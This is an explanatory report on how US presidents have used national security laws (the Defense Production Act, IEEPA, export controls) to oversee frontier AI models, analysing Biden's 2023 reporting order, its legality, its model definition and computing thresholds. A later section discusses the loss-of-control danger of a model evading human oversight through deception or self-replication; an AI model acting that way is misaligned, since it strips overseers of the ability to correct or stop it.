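# National security law as the basis for US oversight of frontier AI models

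## The laws available to a government with no AI statute

The United States has no general statute on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Since October 2023, its presidents have overseen these models with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes: a 1950 act on defense production, a 1977 act on economic emergencies, and export control law. President Joe Biden used the 1950 act to demand safety reports from AI developers. In June 2026, President Donald Trump's administration used export controls to make one developer, Anthropic, withdraw two of its models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called this unprecedented.

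All three are security laws in a broad sense. What they allow a government to do to an AI company is partly a technical matter, and much of it is unsettled. The larger question is whether relying on these laws changed which dangers the government studied. A president who has to justify an action as national defense has a reason to start with weapons and cyberattacks and leave fraud or discrimination to others.

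### Statutes, orders, memoranda and rules

A statute is an act of Congress, and an executive order is a written directive from the president. The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. But their authority to do so is widely accepted, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress. Disputes are about an order's legal effect, since an order has the force of law only if the president can trace it to the Constitution or an act of Congress. Orders based on the Constitution alone tend to concern the armed forces or foreign relations. A domestic order that puts duties on private companies will usually need authorization from a statute.

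The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert the effects of a strike. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Courts now follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, in which he ranked presidential power by its relation to Congress. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, because he then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends heavily on events. His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put Truman in this last category because Congress had already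 laid down methods of seizure that Truman had not used.

For AI, lawyers therefore argue about how far old statutes reach. A president who cites the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the government direct and survey industry for national defense, begins in Jackson's strongest position if the Act's words cover the command. Without such a statute, a president can only ask companies to cooperate, as Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 does. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which developers give the government 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners receive it. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order, and a writer in the legal publication Lawfare wondered why companies would embrace an order that cannot compel them.

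A presidential memorandum differs from an executive order mainly in its title. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has advised that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance rather than its title. The publication rules also differ. The government must print executive orders in the Federal Register, its official gazette, unless they lack general legal effect or bind only federal agencies and staff. It prints a memorandum only when the president decides that the document has general applicability and legal effect. Biden used the memorandum form for NSM-25, the October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI.

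A president can revoke either form. Richards gives the example of an order that George H. W. Bush signed in 1992. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's order in 2009. Congress can make an order's terms last by writing them into a statute, as it did with several sets of sanctions on Russia.

An agency rule, or regulation, applies to companies more directly. Congress delegates to an agency the power to write rules with the force of law. The default procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, is notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final version. The government often uses these instruments in sequence. In April 2020 Trump signed an order finding that meat and poultry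 met the DPA's criteria for protection, and delegated his powers over food contracts to the secretary of agriculture, who could then deal with the meatpackers. Federal administrative procedure law does not let courts review the president's own actions directly, so a company challenging an order usually sues the officials who carry it out.

### Security authority

A security authority is a legal power that Congress granted to protect national defense or national security. Other bodies of law protect particular people from particular harms. Consumer protection law protects buyers from injury and deception, civil rights law protects people from discrimination in areas such as jobs and housing, and product safety law covers goods that injure their users.

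These laws differ in what an official must show before acting. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can treat a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The security laws do not require a showing of consumer injury. An official who uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) must connect the action to national defense. A president who uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) must declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or in large part from abroad. Export controls depend on whether an item leaves the country or reaches a foreign person.

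The Defense Production Act (DPA) defines "national defense" broadly. Congress has widened the definition several times, and it now covers energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, recent administrations have invoked the Act for the COVID-19 pandemic, clean energy technology and mineral production. According to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, the administration planned in October 2026 to spend DPA money on fuel refining to lower prices. A law this broad does not, on its face, limit a president to acting on AI only where weapons are involved.

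Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 relied on both kinds of law. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), set out eight principles. The first was safety and security, and others covered workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. To protect consumers, Biden promised that the government would enforce existing laws. Although the order's goals went well beyond national security, its new reporting duties rested on national security laws, the DPA for AI developers and IEEPA for the duties planned for cloud computing companies.

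### What the existing laws can and cannot do

The fullest survey of these powers came out in July 2024 from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, began by defining what a complete system of oversight would let the government do:

1. track and license the hardware used to make frontier systems;
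2. track and license the creation of those systems;
3. license their dissemination, meaning their release or transfer to others.

Licensing here means requiring permission in advance. The paper then reviews existing federal law in eleven sections, in descending order of likely usefulness. The list is deliberately broad and includes powers that nobody was expected to use. The paper describes in words how likely each use is, but does not predict how any would fare in court, because that would depend on the details of what the government did.

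Five bodies of law struck them as particularly promising.

| Law | What it permits | Examples of its use on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Collecting information from companies; putting defense contracts first; allocating materials and facilities; subsidies | Reports from model developers under the 2023 order |
| Export Administration Regulations | Requiring licences to export listed goods, software and technology, or to supply certain users and uses | Advanced chips from 2022; two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
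| IEEPA | Investigating, regulating or prohibiting transactions with foreigners in a declared emergency | A January 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers |
| Federal funding conditions | Attaching safety terms to federal contracts and, less certainly, grants | A 2024 framework on screening DNA orders, a condition of federal research funds |
| FTC Act | Suing over unfair or deceptive practices; compulsory industry studies | Cases over deceptive chatbots and exaggerated claims for AI tools |

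Each of these laws has a gap that the others do not fill. The Defense Production Act looks the most powerful on paper, because the government could use it to allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its licensing terms. But no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and even in the pandemic officials used the Act for its traditional purpose of increasing production, in that case of masks and ventilators. Bullock and colleagues thought an allocation scheme for AI unlikely. They saw more promise in section 708, a less prominent provision that gives companies a defense against antitrust suits if they make a safety agreement with the president's approval. The government was already using section 705, which lets it collect information and was the basis for Biden's reporting requirement.

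Export rules define "export" broadly, to include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. But they generally exclude software and data that anyone can obtain without restriction, which exempts most openly released models. In *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, Massey (2025), a Marine Corps lawyer, argues that AI is not simply unregulated in the United States, as is commonly thought, because the president has powers over investment, emergencies and exports. Massey finds a similar gap in these powers, however, because they apply to transactions, and downloading open-source code does not involve one.

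The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has an exception for "information" and "informational materials", and in 2024 it was unclear whether that exception would cover sending abroad a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its output. Courts apply a lenient test to funding conditions when they apply to contracts, but a developer can avoid the conditions by declining the government's money.

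The FTC fits the pattern least well because it is the only consumer protection agency among the five. Bullock and colleagues saw its data security lawsuits as a template for AI oversight. Most of those suits ended in settlements that required companies to adopt better practices and submit to outside audits. In a few cases, companies had to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. But Bullock and colleagues also repeated other commentators' view that the FTC's power over unfair practices would be an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development. Likewise, a statute on defense production would be little help to an official trying to stop a hiring model from screening out older applicants.

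Foreign investment reviews and the Atomic Energy Act rank lower. The Act forbids disclosure of data on nuclear weapons design and might cover a model that can work out such data from public sources. Copyright law, antitrust law and the statutes on biological and chemical weapons rank below these. A 1934 communications law might let a president close data centers in an emergency, but nobody has ever used it that way.

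Bullock and colleagues concluded that existing laws do not provide a full system of oversight, which would need substantial new legislation. They added that, in the vast majority of cases, a president should not create a licensing program for a transformative technology without Congress.

Bullock and colleagues asked which laws could help to track and license dangerous models, and they described the regulation of frontier models as a national security imperative, so security laws were always likely to rank highly. If they had asked which laws best protect job applicants from biased software, civil rights statutes would presumably have led the list. The survey is good evidence of what the security laws can do, but weaker evidence that a government worried about AI had to begin with them.

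### The agencies

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, runs surveys of defense-related industries and administers export controls.
- The AI Safety Institute (AISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers; since June 2025 its name has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency for electronic communications, leads work on the classified benchmark that decides which models fall under Executive Order 14409.
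- The Department of Energy looks after nuclear weapons and the national laboratories, and controls access to secret nuclear data.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **January 29, 2024:** The Commerce Department announces that developers must report safety test results, and BIS proposes its rule on foreign cloud customers.
- **October 24, 2024:** Biden signs NSM-25.
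- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **June 2025:** AISI becomes CAISI.
- **September 30, 2025:** Most DPA powers reach their expiry date.
- **November 2025:** Congress extends them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).
- **December 2025:** Congress extends them again, to September 30, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records.
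- **April 2026:** Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **June 5, 2026:** Trump signs the memorandum NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces NSM-25.
- **June 12, 2026:** The Commerce Department uses export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
- **June 26, 2026:** The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes GPT-5.6, a new OpenAI model, as apparently limited to a few US companies at the government's request.
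- **July 1, 2026:** Anthropic's two models return.
- **August 2026:** The administration completes the review framework under Executive Order 14409, an official tells reporters in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- **September 2026:** The framework is still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- **September 30, 2026:** The DPA's extended expiry date arrives.
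- **October 13, 2026:** Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, finds the framework still unpublished.
- **November 2026:** The administration refuses to release information on the framework, The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

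## The power to demand reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, early in the Korean War. The war powers acts of 1941 and 1942 had lapsed, and President Harry Truman's administration wanted similar control over industry. *The AI Executive Order* (2023), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, counts 53 reauthorizations by Congress since then. Three of the Act's original seven titles are still in use.

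Title I lets the government move its own orders to the front of a company's queue. Commerce Department rules provide two ratings. DO-rated contracts go ahead of all unrated work, and DX-rated contracts go ahead of both. The title also covers the allocation of materials and facilities, and officials have threatened to use it against an AI developer. Title III covers subsidies, purchases and loans that expand production. To use it, the president must personally determine that the product is essential to national defense. The Defense Department used Title III in April 2020 to spend $133 million on mask production, and in March 2023 President Joe Biden approved spending on circuit boards and advanced chip packaging, as Bullock and colleagues recount.

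Title VII contains the Act's general provisions, including its definitions, a power to block foreign investments, and section 705, the power to obtain information. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Act only to require companies to report. The order did not prioritize any AI company's contracts or offer any AI company money.

### Section 705

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require any person to keep records and file reports, and he can inspect books and premises and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administering or enforcing the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power includes industry studies, which assess whether American industry can support the national defense.

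Before officials demand information, Congress requires that someone with authority define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and that the government make sure no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 in 1992, but it is still trivial for a large AI company, so the other means of enforcement matter more. The government can ask a federal district court to enforce a subpoena, and a company that disobeys the court is in contempt.

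Officials may not disclose information a company submits if the president deems it confidential or the company requests confidential treatment, unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

Because section 705 serves the rest of the Act, its reach depends on what "national defense" means. The statutory definition covers military production, energy, stockpiling, space, homeland security, emergency preparedness, critical infrastructure, military or infrastructure aid to foreign nations, and "any directly related activity". Mehra (2025) traces how the definition grew in *Executive Orders on AI*, a critical brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. In 1950 it covered only military and atomic energy operations.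 Congress added energy production in 1980, after the oil shocks, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The Act defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health or safety. Biden's order required developers to report any "dual-use foundation model", which it defined using a very similar list, as a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. The resemblance helped the government's legal case, because a danger to the economy or to public health could count as a matter of national defense if it worked through infrastructure that the Act already covered.

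### The ordinary industry survey

In March 2012 President Barack Obama delegated the section 705 power to the Commerce Department through Executive Order 13603. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it mostly to study one industry at a time by sending questionnaires to companies. The agencies that request these studies include the Defense Department, the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA.

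The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the process in rules posted with one of its surveys. BIS first sets the survey's scope and purpose, then sends each company a letter explaining the survey's aims, how it will help the government, and how answers will be kept confidential. Typical questions cover facilities, products, suppliers, customers, employment, finances and research spending. Companies must reply, and they cannot withhold information because of a private non-disclosure agreement. BIS can exempt a business that has no presence in the United States, has no connection with the product, or is less than a year old. It can also extend the deadline, generally by no more than two weeks.

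The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated, when renewing its paperwork clearance, that the programme would have 28,000 respondents, each spending eight to 14 hours on an answer. One assessment, completed in February 2022, examined the supply chains of the information and communications technology industry, and another, from 2018, covered the suppliers of the C-17 military transport aircraft. BIS had studied the American AI sector once before, in 1994. Bullock and colleagues describe such studies as snapshots of an industry's condition.

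### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duties. The stated aim was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Availability is the DPA's traditional concern, while safety and reliability were closer to Biden's own purpose.

The duties applied to any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent" to develop one. Such a company had to give the government information on three matters:

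1. **Training.** Its current and planned work on training, developing or producing such models, including the physical and digital security that protected the training process against sophisticated threats.
2. **Weights.** Who owned and possessed the model's weights, and what security measures protected them from theft.
3. **Red-team results.** How the model performed in red-team testing, a structured search for flaws in which testers often attack the system, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

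Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write guidance for the tests. Until NIST did so, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use; whether it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities; whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and whether it could replicate or spread itself.

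Under a separate duty, companies, individuals and other organizations had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any large-scale computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. This applied whether or not they were training a model. Biden set interim size thresholds for models and clusters and left the secretary of commerce to set later ones.

The order required developers to report "on an ongoing basis" but did not fix an interval. It did not let officials stop a company from training or releasing a model, and section 705 gave them no means to hold back a model that had done badly in a test. This is hard to reconcile with how the White House described the policy. Ben Buchanan, its special adviser on AI, told a reporter that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed to meet that bar.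 *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) also reported that companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard.

### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

BIS sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a public event that the department was using the DPA to survey companies, which had to report each time they trained a new large language model and share the safety data. By July, according to Bullock and colleagues, the department had published no rule or notice about the requirement. Biden had cited the Act as a whole, so they had to infer from the order's wording that the requirement rested on section 705.

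BIS confirmed this in September, when it set out a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have replaced the single survey with a quarterly cycle:

- On April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, each covered company or person would notify BIS of any large training run or cluster under way, or planned for the next six months.
- BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
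- If BIS found an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. Requests for clarification would allow seven days.
- A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The questions would cover the three matters in Biden's order and a fourth, much looser category of other information on the models' safety and reliability, or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time. It estimated that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. With 15 respondents, that would average about 333 hours each, compared with the eight to 14 hours that BIS allows for an ordinary survey reply.

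BIS also had to explain why these reports concerned national defense. It argued that manufacturers were already using AI in military vehicles, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software, and that dual-use foundation models could improve all of these. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models and whether it should stimulate production. It needed test results because an unreliable model could cause deaths in military use, and security details because an adversary might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces relied on. Test results on biological weapons and self-replication would help officials decide whether to invest in the defense industry to counteract such dangers, and whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

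The procurement law blog Inside Government Contracts noted the military emphasis and suggested that it might stem from BIS's reliance on the DPA for its power to run surveys. It advised defense contractors that officials might use the answers to pick models secure enough for national security work. In BIS's account, safety reports would therefore also give the Pentagon information about the market. The emphasis is some evidence that the legal basis influenced how the government described its purpose, but weaker evidence that it influenced the questions, most of which Biden had set more than ten months earlier.

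The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. BIS did not make the proposal a binding rule before President Donald Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, and it has not done so since. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the survey regulations, but the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of its commerce regulations, still ended those regulations at section 702.6 in July 2026.

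The public knows very little about what companies told the government. The proposal refers to "companies that completed the survey", so at least some answered, but it does not name them or give the number of replies or any results. BIS regulations treat every survey response as confidential. Confidential test results may still be useful to the government, but outsiders cannot tell whether any official acted on a report or whether the companies' tests were any good.

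### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A foreign developer can train a large model on chips rented from an American cloud company, which the order calls infrastructure as a service. To learn about such customers, Biden used IEEPA, the 1977 emergency powers law. He relied on an existing emergency over malicious cyber activity, which Obama had declared in April 2015 and later orders had extended, including one from January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term.

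Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose two sets of rules. The first would require American cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that might help someone carry out cyberattacks, and to identify that person. Foreign resellers of those services would have to pass on the same information or lose access.

The second set would require foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities and keep records of customers' names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses they logged in from. The secretary could exempt resellers that followed good security practices. The department proposed rules in January 2024.

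The two reporting powers show how a legal basis can affect which dangers a government names. For developers in the United States, the order listed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control as examples of serious risk. For foreign cloud customers it named only cyberattacks, because the emergency concerned malicious cyber activity, as Biden explained in a letter to Congress sent with the order. Yet the interim test for a foreign customer's model was the same amount of computing power that triggered reports from American developers, so officials would have received notice of much the same kind of model despite the narrower description of the threat.

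### Whether the reporting duty was lawful

The use of the DPA drew objections almost at once. Morrison Foerster noted that executive orders usually instruct government officials, but this one also placed obligations on private companies. The firm left open whether the Act authorized those obligations. In February 2024, Utah and 19 other states filed a comment with NIST. Bullock and colleagues cite it among the challenges to the order's legality, along with those from libertarian writers and technology lobbying groups. Most of the argument concerned section 705, with less dispute over the cloud rules.

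Critics argued that the Act is about producing things, not restricting them. Mehra makes this case most fully. Presidents have used the Act for minerals, weapons parts, vaccines and ventilators, all tangible goods in short supply. AI is not in short supply, and reports about a model do not produce more of it. Mehra believes the information was really meant for future regulation.

Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. BIS's 2018 study of the C-17's suppliers included more than ten pages on physical and cyber security costs, so there was precedent for asking about security. The shortage argument also seems to rest on a mistake about the purpose of an industry study, since one reason to survey an industry is to find out whether it can supply what the military needs. A duty to report does not itself restrict production,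 though complying may take time and money.

Mehra's brief is also weak where it describes the reporting duties as resting on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias, because the passages it quotes as evidence come from the order's general statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and its interim list of tests covers biological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and self-replication. The objection would have been much stronger if the government had demanded reports on discrimination in hiring.

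The argument is stronger on the link between the reports and the Act. Mehra cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court decision about an order that President Bill Clinton based on a procurement statute. On Mehra's reading, even a statute that lets the president do what he deems necessary requires a clear "nexus" between his order and the statute's purposes. BIS explained such a link in detail in September 2024, but this was more than seven months after the survey, and some of the explanation is strained. For example, knowing whether a model can copy itself might help officials decide on defense investments, but that is not the main reason to ask.

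The text of the Act does not support another objection, which was that AI did not present a national emergency. Section 705 does not mention an emergency, and Congress wrote the Act to meet defense needs in peacetime as well as in war. Bullock and colleagues think that, at most, the information demanded has to be relevant to national defense.

A more defensible version of the point is that the Act was never meant for speculative dangers. Mehra would limit it to active crises and foreseeable threats, and so considers several recent uses unlawful, including Trump's 2020 order to keep meatpacking plants open and Biden's measures during the 2022 baby formula shortage. Presidents of both parties have read the Act more broadly. Since 1994, its definition of national defense has also included emergency preparedness, which has to happen before an emergency.

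When George H. W. Bush signed the 1992 reauthorization, he said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on people who own and work in businesses. The remark has no legal force, but Bullock and colleagues treat it as a sign that Biden's use of the section was aggressive by historical standards. Congress seems to have responded to Bush's objection in 2003, when it added industry studies to the section without limiting them to wartime.

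The order's demand for reports "on an ongoing basis" is harder to defend from past practice. Bullock and colleagues, who reject the two arguments above, find this feature unusual because a survey normally ends. BIS's regulations define a survey as a request for information that supports an industry assessment and the development of a study. A quarterly filing with no end date looks more like routine bank supervision than a survey.

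The government's best answer is again the wording of the statute, which lets the president "require such reports and the keeping of such records" without limiting their number. Under the 2003 sentence, the power "includes" industry studies, which implies that it extends to other things. BIS added that AI was advancing so quickly that policymakers needed an "ongoing assessment" to have accurate information. This is a reasonable defense of repeated reporting. The open-ended fourth question is more doubtful because section 705 requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, and a request for any information about risks that concern national security leaves much of that scope to be defined later.

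**Major questions.** The last objection was that so large a matter needs a decision from Congress. It draws on the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Under that doctrine, when an agency claims a power of extraordinary breadth or of great economic and political significance, a court should hesitate before concluding that Congress meant to grant it. Mehra argues that the doctrine might cover Biden's order because companies would have to prepare detailed disclosures and might delay their products, and because AI was an active political issue, with legislators in 45 states introducing 694 bills on it in 2024. Mehra concedes that no cost figures were available and that courts have mostly applied the doctrine to agency regulations, not to presidential orders.

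This argument seems weak as applied to the reports. When BIS proposed the rule, it counted at most 15 companies above the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, though it expected the number to grow. It estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying. Congress had also explicitly granted the power to require reports. The doctrine would be a much greater obstacle to a system in which companies needed permission to release a model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks to AI regulation, favors such a system but concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation to create it.

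The Supreme Court returned to the major questions doctrine in February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a case about tariffs that Trump had imposed under a different security law, IEEPA, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" importation does not include tariffs. All six majority justices agreed that the statute's text did not permit the tariffs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). Only three of them relied on the doctrine, as King, Farah and Clark (2026) reported in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*.

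The ruling matters to AI oversight because it shows that courts will read a statute closely even when a president cites an emergency or a foreign threat. Venable's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), another law firm's analysis, predicts that it will influence how lower courts treat claims of executive power generally. But the ruling probably would not have defeated Biden's reporting duties. The tariffs failed because IEEPA does not mention tariffs, whereas section 705 does mention reports. The cloud rules did rest on IEEPA, but asking who is renting American computers is closer to investigating or regulating a foreign transaction than imposing a tariff is. The ruling would be a more serious problem for a president who tried to use a general power over contracts or transactions to create a licensing system for AI models.

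Mehra's own proposals would push a president to rely even more on security justifications. In Mehra's view, a lawful order needs a concrete link to defense capabilities, specific threats, and measures that serve tangible defense needs. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the president presented it as protection against foreign adversaries. The government could therefore get some of the same information, with less legal risk, if the president dropped the language about society at large.

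No court had ruled on these questions when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nobody had filed a lawsuit by July 2024, when Bullock and colleagues published their survey, and Mehra was still discussing how judges might rule in the month of the revocation. The companies with the clearest standing to sue were the few that had received the government's survey, and they had little reason to do so. Many leading developers had already promised to share safety information voluntarily, and suing would have meant a public fight over reports that only the government would see.

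## Which models and which dangers the 2023 order covered

President Joe Biden's order imposed a reporting duty on developers of "dual-use foundation models". In export control law, "dual-use" describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The order instead defined the term by the harm a model could do, whether or not the model had military uses.

### The definition

The definition has five conditions, and a model has to meet all of them:

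1. **Broad data.** The developer trained it on broad data, such as a large part of the public web, and not on records gathered for a single task.
2. **Self-supervision.** It "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word in a sentence, without labels written by people.
3. **Size.** It has at least "tens of billions" of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The order does not give an exact minimum.
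4. **Range.** It is useful in many different contexts.
5. **Dangerous ability.** It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

Most large language models meet the first four conditions, so whether the order covers a model usually depends on the fifth. That condition is also the vaguest, because the order does not specify what test score counts as "high" performance or how much expected harm makes a risk "serious".

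A model that refuses to help with a weapon still meets the fifth condition if someone could easily retrain it to help, and the order adds that safeguards against misuse do not take a model outside the definition. This rule is sensible, because users often find ways around refusals and anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals away. It also meant that a developer could not avoid the reporting duty by promising that its product was safe.

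### The three named dangers

Biden gave three examples of how a model could pose such a risk. He introduced them with the words "such as by", so the list is not exhaustive.

The first example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Assessing this means comparing what untrained people can do with and without the model. A model that only saved time for an experienced virologist would not fit the example, though it might still meet the general test of a serious risk to security.

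The second danger is powerful offensive cyber operations, in which a model automatically finds and exploits software vulnerabilities "against a wide range of potential targets". A model that could break into only one make of router would not qualify.

The third example is "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This is a loss-of-control risk, in which an AI system acts outside human direction in ways people cannot readily correct or stop. The weapons example concerns people who misuse a model, and the cyber example is easiest to read that way too, but in the third the threat can come from the model itself. Biden still put it in the same definition as nerve agents and cyberattacks and enforced that definition through a statute on defense production, so using a security law did not keep loss of control off the government's list of AI dangers.

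The order treated evasion of human control more narrowly than the other two dangers. Its wording covers only evasion by deception or concealment, though a system could also escape correction openly by acting too fast for anyone to intervene. The four subjects on which companies had to report early test results included self-replication but not deception. In its September 2024 proposal for a reporting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified collecting the self-replication results as a way to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state actors who might use these models. That explanation does not cover a model that copies itself without anyone's instruction. BIS had to connect every question to the defense industry, which was probably easier to do for hostile users than for models acting on their own.

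### The computing thresholds

Biden wanted reports on planned models as well as finished ones, and nobody can test the abilities of a planned model. He therefore tied the duty to report to computing power, using interim thresholds that the secretary of commerce was to replace and keep up to date. The thresholds are measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

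| Subject | Biden's order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | Same figure, but in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in one data center, with network links above 100 gigabits a second | Capacity above 10^20 operations a second, with links above 300 gigabits a second and no single-site condition |

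The threshold is a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences, such as DNA or the amino acids in a protein. This is presumably because such models are usually much smaller than chatbots but could still help someone design a pathogen.

The thresholds and the definition of a dual-use foundation model cover different models. A biological model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion units of sequence, takes about 10^23 operations and crosses the lower threshold, although it has too few parameters to meet the definition. Biden's interim rule applied to "any model" above the thresholds. BIS wrote that it meant its proposed rule to cover dual-use foundation models, but the text also applied to any training run above 10^26 operations. Read literally, both rules would have covered an enormous but harmless weather-forecasting model, but not a general model below the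 threshold, even if tests had already shown it to be dangerous.

The government wanted reports because of the three dangers, but it used computing power to determine who had to file them. A computing threshold does not distinguish weapons risks from discrimination or any other harm. If security law narrowed the government's attention, it did so through the questions officials asked about the models that met the threshold.

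A common rule estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

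Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The result is 4% below the threshold, so the developer would not have to report the model. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would take it over the threshold. The later stages of training, in which developers reward a model for good answers, might also do so, because BIS defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. However, BIS proposed to require reporting when a single "training run" exceeded the threshold, and it did not explain whether to add together successive runs on the same model. Biden's order refers to the computing power used to train the model, which suggests adding them.

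A cluster's rated capacity is a theoretical maximum, and real training uses only part of it. If a cluster at the order's threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations a second, runs at 40% of capacity, it performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. At that rate, it would pass the biological threshold in about 42 minutes and reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip when Biden signed the order, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a reportable cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them. The order counted operations on 8-bit numbers equally, and the chip performs those about twice as fast, so 50,000 chips would have been enough.

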